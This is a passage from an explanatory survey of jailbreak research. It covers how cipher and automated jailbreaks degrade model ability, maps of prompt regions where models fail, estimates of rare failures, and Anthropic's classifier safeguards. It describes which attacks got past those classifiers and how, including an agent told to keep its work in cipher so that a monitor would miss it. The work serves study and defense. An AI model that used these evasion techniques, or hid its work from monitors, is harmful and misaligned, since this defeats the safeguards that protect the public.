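The average loss over the six runs was 12.0% on WMDP's biology questions and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. Zhu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks reduce performance more on tasks that need reasoning. They ranked the five tests by how much models normally gain from reasoning before they answer, and the losses for Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus models followed nearly the same order. Haiku 4.5's losses did not follow this order, apparently because it often failed to decode the question and so could not reason about it.

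The researchers acknowledge that five tests are too few to establish that jailbroken models lose more ability on tests that need more reasoning, and the results don't fit that pattern exactly. ProtocolQA needs more reasoning than WMDP, but its average loss was slightly lower, at 11.6%. CloningScenarios had the highest loss, 24.6%, although reasoning helps less there than on GPQA.

CloningScenarios is also the only test on which extra thinking did not reduce the loss. Going from ordinary to maximum effort raised Opus 4.6's accuracy from 75.8% to 97.0% without jailbreaks, but only from 62.7% to 73.2% with them. Its relative loss therefore grew from 17% to 25%. Without this test, the average loss at maximum effort would be 3.5%, less than half the published figure.

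The cloning result deserves attention because cloning, like making a weapon, takes many steps, but the test is small. Its questions are also very long, and a cipher makes them far longer. The typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to a cloning question, compared with about 1,300 to 2,200 on the other tests. The model may have struggled more with the volume of disguised text than with the biology.

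Zhu and colleagues suggest an explanation for the effect of reasoning, though they did not test it. Handling a complicated jailbreak may use up some of the capacity the model needs for the problem, and small errors may then build up from one step to the next. They cite a 2025 study by Guo, Sleight and Roger, which found that models reasoned poorly when they had to write their reasoning in a cipher, even if they could translate the cipher accurately.

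The loss was much larger in a small test of an agent. The researchers gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work to other agents. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Under nine of the jailbreaks, it lost an average of 40% of that score, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%.

The 40% figure is hard to interpret. When the researchers disguised only the initial request, the agent decoded it once and then worked in plain language, which a monitor would notice. So for the cipher jailbreaks, they told the agent to keep its work in cipher throughout. It did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the jailbreak. A full disguise might have reduced the agent's ability more, but a skilled attacker might also find one that reduces it less. The researchers call the results preliminary.

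In AgentHarm, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost no ability, despite being an older model. But that jailbreak was a fixed passage of text, and the agent did not have to disguise its work. The tasks and scoring also differed. Working as an agent does not seem to cause the loss by itself, though having to hide every step might.

### Why the studies disagree about capability

Zhu and colleagues concluded that the jailbreak tax is lower for more capable models, but Nikolić and colleagues concluded that it is not. At least four differences between the studies could help explain the disagreement.

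The two studies tested different generations of models. In the earlier study, Llama 3.1's accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 69.5% for the smallest version to 82.8% for the largest. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the later study, scored 82.2%. The strongest Llama model was therefore about as capable on this test as the weakest model in the later study, so losses from jailbreaking could have stayed flat across the Llama models and fallen in more capable ones. However, WMDP mainly tests knowledge, and the ability to follow a complicated prompt may matter more. From Haiku 4.5 to the strongest Opus run, the WMDP score without a jailbreak rose by less than eight points, while the loss on that test fell from 33% to 2%.

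The choice of jailbreaks probably matters more. The worst losses in the earlier study came from programs that rewrite the request, while Zhu and colleagues tested mostly ciphers, and no jailbreaks that need a language model to construct them. A stronger model can learn to read a cipher and recover the whole question. But if a rewriting program has left out a number or changed what the question asks, a stronger model can only give a better answer to the altered question. The results agree fairly well where the two sets of jailbreaks overlap. Example conversations reduced Llama's ability only a little, and strings found by computer search barely reduced that of the Claude models.

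Zhu and colleagues also tested each jailbreak with ten question formats and counted its best result. No format was best in more than about 20% of cases, and using only one would have understated, by several percentage points, the accuracy that most jailbreaks preserve. They scored the baseline the same way, so the method does not automatically make the loss look smaller. But stronger models gained more from formats that broke the task into stages, while Haiku 4.5 most often did best when it answered immediately. Part of the trend may therefore reflect how well a model uses this extra help, which a determined attacker could also provide.

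Finally, Nikolić and colleagues leave out unanswered questions, while Zhu and colleagues count them as wrong. For the same responses, counting them as wrong can only give an equal or larger loss, so this difference cannot explain why the Claude models lost so little. It could help explain the trend, though. If Haiku 4.5 cannot read a cipher and gives no usable answer, its loss rises under Zhu and colleagues' measure but not under the jailbreak tax. As models learn to read more ciphers, their loss under Zhu and colleagues' measure will shrink even if the answers they do give are no more accurate.

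The question formats also make the losses hard to compare. A model can guess on WMDP, so the tax there could hardly exceed 68% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, while the word problems had no options to guess from. All five of Zhu and colleagues' tests were multiple-choice. In the two-stage formats, the model saw the answer options in plain language even when the rest of the question was in cipher, so it could sometimes pick the right one without understanding the question. An attacker with an open-ended question has no options to offer, so the real loss under a difficult cipher is probably larger than the table shows.

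Both conclusions could be right for the jailbreaks each team tested. There is good evidence that more capable Claude models lose less accuracy to ciphers and other fixed tactics, but no such evidence for automated rewriting, which the later study left out. Testing rewriting on the same range of Claude models, and reporting the loss both ways, would do much to settle the question.

### From Claude to real attacks

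Zhu and colleagues studied only Claude models, though they expect the trend to hold for others. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) provides some support. It tested models from several developers on harmless questions in deliberately obscure wording. Reasoning models lost roughly 20% to 30% of their accuracy, compared with 45% to 50% for general-purpose models. People at undergraduate level answered both the plain and the obscure versions almost perfectly. None of these questions involved a jailbreak, so the result is evidence about disguised wording in general.

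Zhu and colleagues also used harmless questions, so the losses might be larger in practice if a jailbroken model still leaves out details when answering hazardous ones. None of the experiments so far combines a real hazardous question, a model that would normally refuse it and an objectively checkable answer. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training, and that testers use harmful tasks with checkable results, such as cybersecurity tasks.

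The average over 28 jailbreaks also differs from what an attacker would face, because Anthropic's current classifiers stop most of them. When Zhu and colleagues tried each jailbreak with 25 harmful biology prompts on three Claude models, most almost never got past the classifier. One elaborate cipher got past it 52% to 92% of the time, depending on the model, but reduced the model's ability by about a third. A jailbreak based on planted instructions succeeded 84% of the time on two of the models and reduced ability by 10% to 14%. The strongest automated attack got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time, and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost only about 2% of its accuracy on the proxy tests under this attack.

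## Where in the space of prompts models fail

When a prompt gets past a safeguard, the developer needs to know whether many similar prompts would too. A failure region is a group of related prompts on which a model tends to give unsafe answers.

Testers can't identify a failure region from a single failing prompt or an average success rate. Suppose a tester tries 100 prompts and ten get unsafe answers, a success rate of 10%. The ten may have nothing in common. But if they are the only ten in which the user claims a professional qualification, the success rate in that region is 100%, and an attacker who notices the pattern can succeed every time. A developer who blocks only one of the ten prompts hardly makes the model safer.

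### Mapping a model's failures

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) mapped failure regions in three models. A language model scored each prompt from 0 to 1 on two dimensions. The first was how indirect the request was, from a plain question to a highly metaphorical or hypothetical one. The second was how much authority the user claimed, from none to that of an administrator or expert. Dividing each dimension into 25 steps produced a grid of 625 cells.

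A search program then tried 15,000 new prompts on each model, one at a time. Two judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored every response from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and the prompt's score was the highest of the ten. Each cell kept only its highest-scoring prompt and counted as unsafe if that prompt scored above 0.5. A group of adjoining unsafe cells is a failure region, which Munshi and colleagues call a "behavioral attraction basin".

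| Model | Cells filled | Unsafe cells | Unsafe share of filled cells | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The unsafe cells for Llama-3-8B formed almost one continuous region. Those for GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, were patchier. They clustered where requests were direct and claimed little or moderate authority, and along the edge of the map where requests claimed the most authority. Safe cells lay among them, so a small change in a prompt could switch the model from a safe response to an unsafe one.

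Munshi and colleagues also ran a smaller search of five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3, with 3,000 prompts per model. The average number of unsafe cells ranged from 71 for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 146 for Mistral Large 3, and 28 cells were unsafe for every model. This suggests that models from different developers share some failure regions, although the published counts of shared and unshared cells don't add up to 625.

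### What the percentages mean

The 93.9% for Llama-3-8B is the share of cells filled by the search that were unsafe. One bad response makes a cell unsafe, however many other prompts in that cell the model handled well, so the figure doesn't measure the share of prompts that got unsafe answers. Across the whole grid, including the cells the search left empty, 59% of cells were found unsafe for Llama-3-8B and 23% for GPT-OSS-20B. It is unknown whether the empty cells are safe.

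The share of cells found unsafe also depends on the search method, so it isn't the model's failure rate. Given the same number of prompts, a second method filled 395 cells for GPT-OSS-20B, of which 73 were unsafe (18.5%, compared with 64.3% for the first method).

Munshi and colleagues chose the map's two dimensions in advance, and neither describes the subject of the request. Two neighboring cells might hold a question about fraud and one about self-harm, and a developer would probably have to fix those failures separately. Other dimensions, such as language or answer format, would produce a different map. The researchers acknowledge that using two dimensions loses information and that people still need to check the judges for bias. GPT-5-Mini also placed the prompts on the map and helped produce new ones, even when it was the model under test.

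None of the ten categories covers biological or chemical weapons. Malware is the closest to a hazardous topic, but the published maps do not show it separately from the other categories. A model whose map shows no failures could still have a failure region in virology.

The finding that GPT-5-Mini had no unsafe cells also depends on the cutoff. A cell had to score above 0.50 to count as unsafe, and the model's highest score was exactly 0.50. Three other search methods also peaked at 0.50 on this model, which suggests that the scoring method capped the scores. The study's settings appear to give equal weight to the judges' yes-or-no labels and their average probability. If so, a response that both judges labeled safe could never score above 0.50, and we can infer little from a score of 0.50 about how close the model came to a harmful answer.

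In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) made a new and much sparser map of GPT-5-Mini, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and a lower cutoff of 0.30. Seven of the 14 filled cells counted as unsafe. GPT-5-Mini still looks much safer than the other two models, but the zero in the table is not evidence that it has no failure regions.

### Whether rewriting prompts can remove a region

One possible defense is a program that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it. Bhatt and colleagues proved that no such program can have all of these properties at once:

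- It rewrites similar prompts in similar ways.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It makes every response safe.

The theorem assumes that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that a path of tiny changes can lead from any prompt to any other. It also assumes that the harm score changes gradually along the path and that the space contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

This is because if you gradually change a safe prompt into an unsafe one, its score reaches the cutoff at some point. The program must leave the safe prompts just before that point unchanged. Because it treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave the prompt at the cutoff unchanged, so that prompt still scores at the cutoff instead of below it.

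A single borderline prompt may be harmless, but Bhatt and colleagues also proved that, under some conditions, a whole region of prompts remains unsafe after rewriting. The proof assumes limits on how abruptly the harm score and the rewriting can change, so near the borderline prompt the program can lower scores only by a limited amount, which grows with distance from that prompt. The unsafe region exists if the harm score rises faster than that amount in some direction.

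The proof is computer-verified, but its assumptions fit real prompts loosely. Prompts are strings of text and form a continuous space only once someone assigns them coordinates. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues proved a much weaker result. A program that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one, which a practical program can easily do.

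The theorem also doesn't cover safety training, checks on the model's output, or classifiers that block a request outright. It doesn't apply to classifiers because two nearly identical prompts can fall on opposite sides of a classifier's threshold.

Bhatt and colleagues simulated defenses that move prompts toward safer cells without having to treat neighboring prompts alike. They used a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo with 66 unsafe cells. When each prompt could move at most one step, 55 cells remained unsafe. With a limit of five steps, three remained unsafe, and with a limit of eight, none did.

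Munshi and colleagues tried three defenses on Llama-3-8B. One filtered out text that a model predicts poorly, one paraphrased each prompt, and one rewrote prompts using a written set of principles. The cell counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Defense | Cells filled | Unsafe cells | Unsafe share of filled cells | Originally unsafe cells that stayed unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
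| None | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | – |
| Filter for unusual text | 329 | 310 | 94.2% | 76.5% |
| Paraphrasing | 318 | 283 | 89.0% | 70.0% |
| Rewriting by principles | 117 | 107 | 91.5% | 27.3% |

Munshi and colleagues emphasize that the unsafe share barely changed, but the number of unsafe cells fell by more than two thirds under the principle-based rewriter. Part of that drop may only mean that the search reached fewer cells, and unreached cells are not necessarily safe. The table is good evidence that none of these defenses removed every failure, but the unsafe share alone greatly understates the rewriter's effect.

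Munshi and colleagues also report that no harm score after a defense fell below the minimum that the theory predicts. This was a very weak test because the prediction could hardly have failed. Scores can't be negative. If we use their estimates and measure distances on the map, the predicted minimum is below zero for any prompt more than about 0.006 from the nearest safe one, and each cell of the map is 0.04 wide.

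### Failures too rare for an ordinary test

A map of the prompts that make a model fail doesn't show how likely a user is to write one of them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of automated jailbreak searches in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. These searches concentrate on prompts that work, so they don't show how common those prompts are.

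Even a very low failure rate matters when a model has many users. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 100,000 hazardous requests. A million such requests would produce about ten dangerous answers, but a test of 1,000 would produce none about 99% of the time (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99). At 95% confidence, a test of 1,000 requests that produces no dangerous answers rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%, which is 300 times the rate in this example.

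Failures can be rare because few people send the prompts that cause them. They can also be rare because the model samples its words partly at random, so a prompt it normally refuses can get a harmful answer once in thousands of tries. Most tests collect only one or a few responses per prompt, so they will miss nearly all failures of this second kind.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put the 313 StrongREJECT questions to five small open models without any jailbreak and collected 10,000 responses to each question. For comparison, they also collected one response per question with the randomness turned off. They counted a response as harmful if a version of the StrongREJECT judge scored it at least 0.75.

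| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one response | Questions with a harmful answer, 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 and the two models above it in the table looked almost equally safe on one response, but differed greatly after 10,000.

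The judge's mistakes add up over repeated tries, but they can't easily explain the whole pattern. Even if every failure recorded for Olmo-3-7B were a mistake, the same error rate would produce false failures on only about 18% of Llama-3.1-8B's questions, compared with the 74% recorded. However, the judge may misclassify Llama's responses more often than Olmo's.

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in four small open models from the Llama 2 and Qwen families. They used 100 prompts from each of four public test sets. On average, 45% of prompts got at least one unsafe answer in 16 responses, 70% in 64, and 97% in 1,024.

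Most responses in such a sample are refusals that differ only slightly, so Hajra and colleagues developed a way to find failures with fewer complete responses. Their program writes short beginnings of 1,024 responses, repeatedly narrows them to a smaller set that is fluent and varied in meaning, and finishes only those that remain. Finishing 16 responses revealed failures on 83% of prompts, and finishing 64 revealed failures on 96%. Producing the 64 took 8% to 29% of the time needed to write all 1,024 in full.

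The varied failures were also more useful for training. Before retraining, one model gave at least one unsafe answer to 75% of prompts when sampled 64 times per prompt. Retraining on failures from ordinary sampling cut that share to 36%, and retraining on the more varied failures cut it to 24%.

These success rates probably overstate the danger. Hajra and colleagues used a single classifier to judge responses. If it wrongly flagged 0.3% of them as harmful, the model would appear to fail on 95% of prompts after 1,024 responses. The researchers also added the same random text to every prompt, so the requests were not quite plain. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, was more resistant, failing on 56% of the prompts in one set after 1,024 responses. Neither study tested a leading commercial model or checked whether the harmful answers were correct.

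### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues used a cheaper method to estimate how often a single prompt fails. They altered numbers inside a model to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then corrected for the difference. If *q*(*x*) is the chance that the unsafe version writes response *x*, and *p*(*x*) is the chance that the original does, then

estimated failure rate = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)

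Here *k* is the number of responses from the unsafe version, and *h* is 1 if the judge classifies a response as harmful and 0 if not. A harmful response that the original model is 10,000 times less likely to write than the unsafe version gets a weight of 1/10,000. The method can estimate failure rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses, but it requires access to the model's weights.

Because these estimates take less compute, the researchers could test how sensitive the failure rate is to wording. They had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 StrongREJECT questions, with no attempt to make them work as jailbreaks. The failure rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate rose from about one in a million for the original to 19% for the worst rewording.

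Picking the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect, as does picking the best of many jailbreaks. But when Angell and colleagues sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers did appear sooner. So a prompt that almost never fails can be very close to one that fails often, and testing a question in a single wording reveals little about nearby wordings. This is also a reason to be cautious about maps, since one cell may contain prompts with very different failure rates.

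Four questions, all about biosecurity, are missing from this experiment because Grok-3 refused to reword them. The results therefore leave out the questions closest to hazardous topics.

### Predicting a large deployment from a small test

Researchers have tried to predict rare failures without collecting enormous samples. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used 100 attempts per question to predict how often jailbreaks would succeed within 1,000 attempts. The simplest method uses each question's observed success rate, but this treats a question with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible to jailbreak, when its true success rate may be one in 500.

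Feng and colleagues instead assumed that the true rates vary across questions according to a standard statistical curve, the beta distribution, and fitted the curve to the results. If *n* is the number of attempts in the test and *N* is the larger number they want to predict, then

success within *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − success within *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

The exponent α comes from the fitted curve and determines how quickly the share of questions on which jailbreaks have not yet worked shrinks with more attempts. If jailbreaks work on 70% of questions within 100 attempts and α is 0.5, the formula predicts that they will work on 1 − 0.3 × √0.1, or about 91%, within 1,000.

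Over 12 combinations of tactic, model (Llama-3.1-8B or GPT-4.1-mini) and judge, the predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The largest average error for any one combination was about six points. The fitted curve applies only to the questions, tactic, model and judge that produced it, and its predictions include any mistakes the judge made.

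That method predicts the results of more attempts at known questions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addressed the harder problem of predicting how a model will respond to new prompts, using requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a helpful-only Claude model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out instructions. Most of the experiments measured the chance that a model would respond with one particular sentence containing harmful information.

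The forecast uses only the ten riskiest prompts in a small test. A larger set of prompts tends to contain a riskier worst prompt, and the increase follows a regular pattern. If *Q*(*n*) is the expected failure rate for the riskiest of *n* prompts, then −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by about the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts fails once in a million tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 fails once in 10,000. The natural logarithm of the number of tries per failure falls from 13.8 to 9.2, about two thirds of its previous value. If it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 would fail about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could therefore foresee a serious failure from a test in which every prompt looked nearly safe.

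When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true rate 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the prompts instead of the riskiest ones. A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

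The forecasts' average error across all test sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of at least 3,000. A developer could use such a forecast as a warning, but not as a precise estimate of risk.

Jones and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled complete responses and checked for a keyword associated with the instructions for each substance, which is only a rough sign of a useful answer. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest prompt would produce the keyword in more than half of its responses.

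Small chances of failure add up across prompts, as they do across repeated tries, so the total risk can be high even if no single prompt fails often. Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 or 1,000 prompts to forecast this total for up to 500,000. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

These experiments covered at most three orders of magnitude, but a leading assistant may receive billions of requests. They also assumed that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. Angell and colleagues also made accurate forecasts for "unseen" prompts, but they split their rewordings at random, so wordings of the same question would have ended up in both the test and deployment sets.

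OpenAI has tried to make the test prompts more realistic by simulating the conversations a model will have after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that this method estimated misbehavior rates better than a set of deliberately challenging prompts did in six of nine categories of disallowed content. The simulation did better in all four categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only two of the other five. The method is less useful for very rare events, because a simulation of any practical size will contain few or none.

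Eshra and colleagues propose reaching rare events in stages. Their program samples prompts from a fixed distribution, keeps those with the most severe responses, and generates more prompts from the same part of the distribution. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach behavior with a probability of about one in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 responses and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the only failure the researchers measured on those models was responses that ran on far too long. The prompts were also artificial, and the researchers caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

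Attackers who change their prompts after each failure are a harder problem, and Jones and colleagues did not test this case. An attacker who finds a region of prompts where the model fails can draw every later prompt from it, and will then succeed far more often than any forecast based on ordinary use predicts.

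## How the measurements shape safeguards

An attacker who can change the prompt after every failure will probably find a wording that refusal training misses. Developers therefore add other safeguards to their most capable models. They screen requests and responses with classifiers, send risky requests to a weaker model, reserve some abilities for vetted users and watch accounts for signs of misuse. They can also try to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model. All of these measures have drawbacks, most of which fall on people with no bad intentions.

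### Refusal training on its own

Refusal training works best against plain requests and adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, but it is weak against jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested different versions of Claude on a sample of prompts that people had written to get past Anthropic's safeguards. A helpful-only version gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and refusal training lowered this to only about 14%. The 16% is probably low because many attackers had changed the meaning of the question until the answer was no longer harmful. In a separate test, where every jailbreak had worked on a helpful-only model, the refusal-trained model blocked just 14% of them.

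Developers can train a model on the attacks that succeeded against it, but in Anthropic's early experiments this training did not generalize reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. Wei and colleagues described this problem as mismatched generalization. Newer training does much better against a fixed set of prompts, as GPT-6 Astra's biology results showed, but a real attacker can adapt to the model.

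Refusal training also causes some over-blocking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% of 1,000 chemistry conversations drawn from a public collection of ordinary users' chats.

### Classifiers built from written rules

Sharma and colleagues designed their classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single tactics that work across most questions in a hazardous area. They reasoned that a beginner trying to make a weapon needs detailed, correct help at nearly every step and can't tell when an answer is wrong. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten is therefore of little use to a beginner.

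Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what to block and what to allow. The chemical weapons version blocks help with acquiring, producing and weaponizing certain restricted chemicals, but allows questions about common medicines and school chemistry. It also lists harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting, that this classifier should ignore. When the researchers left out the training examples based on these permissions, the classifiers caught far fewer jailbreaks at the same rate of false alarms.

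A helpful-only model then writes requests and responses for every category in the rules. Another model removes accidental refusals, and a program creates variations by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and putting them inside known jailbreaks. Anthropic adds harmless text from contractors. Because a model writes most of the data, the company can change the rules and retrain a classifier without collecting new examples by hand.

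The 2025 system used two classifiers. One read the request. The other read the response as the model wrote it and, after each token, estimated the chance that the complete response would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the text. In a test on about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the system stopped the text too late 1.17% of the time, after something harmful had appeared.

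Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a model scored each answer against a list of points from a helpful-only model's answers. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half as much detail as the helpful-only model. The most successful participant matched its full detail on six questions.

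Many of the best-scoring reports scored well more because of how answers were graded than because of any weakness in the classifiers. Participants asked a harmless-sounding version of the question, or got the model to write so much that it covered many of the points on the grading list by chance. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the response.

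The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The researchers then built a cheaper and more selective system covering chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of a new set of jailbreaks, raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers tested this second system only against automated attacks. The paper's abstract mentions thousands of hours of human attacks alongside the low refusal rate, but those attacks were on the prototype.

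Sharma and colleagues use a calculation to show why partial protection might be enough. Suppose a project has 50 steps, and an attacker with full help completes each one 95% of the time. The chance of finishing is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Then suppose safeguards leave the attacker with a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed answer 40% of the time, and that a half-detailed answer leads to success only half the time. The chance of completing a step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of finishing falls to 0.77⁵⁰, or about one in 470,000.

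The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that a failed step ends the project. A person can ask again, try another source or repeat the experiment, so the true reduction would be much smaller. The calculation still explains why Anthropic worries more about one tactic that works everywhere than about scattered failures.

### Reading a response together with its request

Further attacks exposed two gaps in the 2025 design. Some attackers scattered pieces of a request through harmless text, which the request classifier missed. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to the response classifier, which processed the answer without the question. Cunningham and colleagues closed much of the second gap by replacing both classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which processes the response together with the request. This also helps with scattered requests,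 because the model often has to put the pieces together in its response.

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so the researchers split the work into two stages. A small classifier screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because each leads only to a second check.

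The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe that reads the numbers inside Claude as it writes. Claude computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. By the paper's estimate for one open model, a probe takes about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Training the probe was harder, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. A harmful response may begin with the same harmless sentences as a safe one. If the probe had to predict the label at every token, it would learn to score those sentences as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens at a time, which smooths out brief spikes, and then gave each position *t* in the text a weight in training of

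*wₜ* = exp(*zₜ*) / Σ exp(*zₛ*)

where *zₜ* is the averaged score at that position and the sum runs over all positions. Suppose a text has just two positions, a harmless opening that scores −4 and a later passage that scores 3. The opening gets less than 0.1% of the weight, so the probe can call it harmless without penalty. A confident false alarm gets a great deal of weight, as it should, since one alarm is enough to stop a response.

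When the probe flags an exchange, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads it too, and the system combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Together, the probe and the classifier caught more jailbreaks than either did alone. They tended to make different mistakes, presumably because the probe uses Claude's internal state and the classifier uses only the text.

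Paid testers attacked all four designs with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (old pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
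| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The drop in computation is the clearest result. If the old pair added about 25% to the computation needed to run the model, as the 2025 system did, the final version would add roughly 1%.

The gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few high-risk jailbreaks. If the first and last systems had been equally vulnerable and every attempt equally likely to succeed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through.

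Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.073% for their own version of the older design. They also compare it with the 0.38% rate in the 2025 paper, which suggests a nearly eightfold improvement and so overstates the fall in over-blocking. The two-stage system without the probe refused less traffic than the final one.

Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the last two systems. Experts outside the program found some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The strongest automated attack in Zhu and colleagues' later tests also got past Anthropic's classifier nearly every time. Classifiers have made universal jailbreaks much harder to find, but a skilled attacker with enough time can still find them.

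These classifiers fail because they misjudge some text, and a developer has to choose which kind of mistake to accept. Bhatt and colleagues' theorem about rewriting prompts doesn't apply to them.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

A classifier produces a score, and the developer decides how high it must be to trigger a block. Lowering this threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks can be harmless.

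Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The table shows three possible thresholds, with invented but plausible error rates.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Share of harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 0.01% | 100 | 56% |
| Medium | 95 | 0.05% | 500 | 84% |
| Low | 99 | 1% | 10,000 | 99% |

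At the medium threshold, the classifier is wrong about only one harmless request in 2,000, yet five of every six blocks hit someone with a legitimate question. In general, if *r* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then

harmless share of blocks = (1 − *r*) × *f* / ((1 − *r*) × *f* + *r* × *d*)

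When *r* is tiny, the harmless share stays high unless *f* is tiny too.

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 15 more harmful requests and blocks about 400 more harmless ones, or 27 for each extra catch. Lowering it from medium to low catches only four more and blocks about 2,400 harmless requests for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one harmful answer could do. Blocking 2,400 harmless requests could be justified to stop one that might help someone start an epidemic, but not to stop one about shoplifting.

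To limit over-blocking, Sharma and colleagues searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while raising the refusal rate by no more than half a percentage point on one large set of ordinary conversations. They set looser limits on two other sets.

Even with a limit on overall refusals, a few users can receive most of them. The finished system blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of the graduate-level ones in GPQA. A research chemist would therefore have met far more refusals than one would expect from the average of 0.38 points. Larger classifiers blocked fewer harmless questions while catching as many jailbreaks, so the errors are at least partly due to limited ability. A classifier needs to understand advanced chemistry to tell which advanced questions are dangerous.

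### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

A false alarm inconveniences the user less if the system still gives an answer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. If the classifiers flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the system notified the user.

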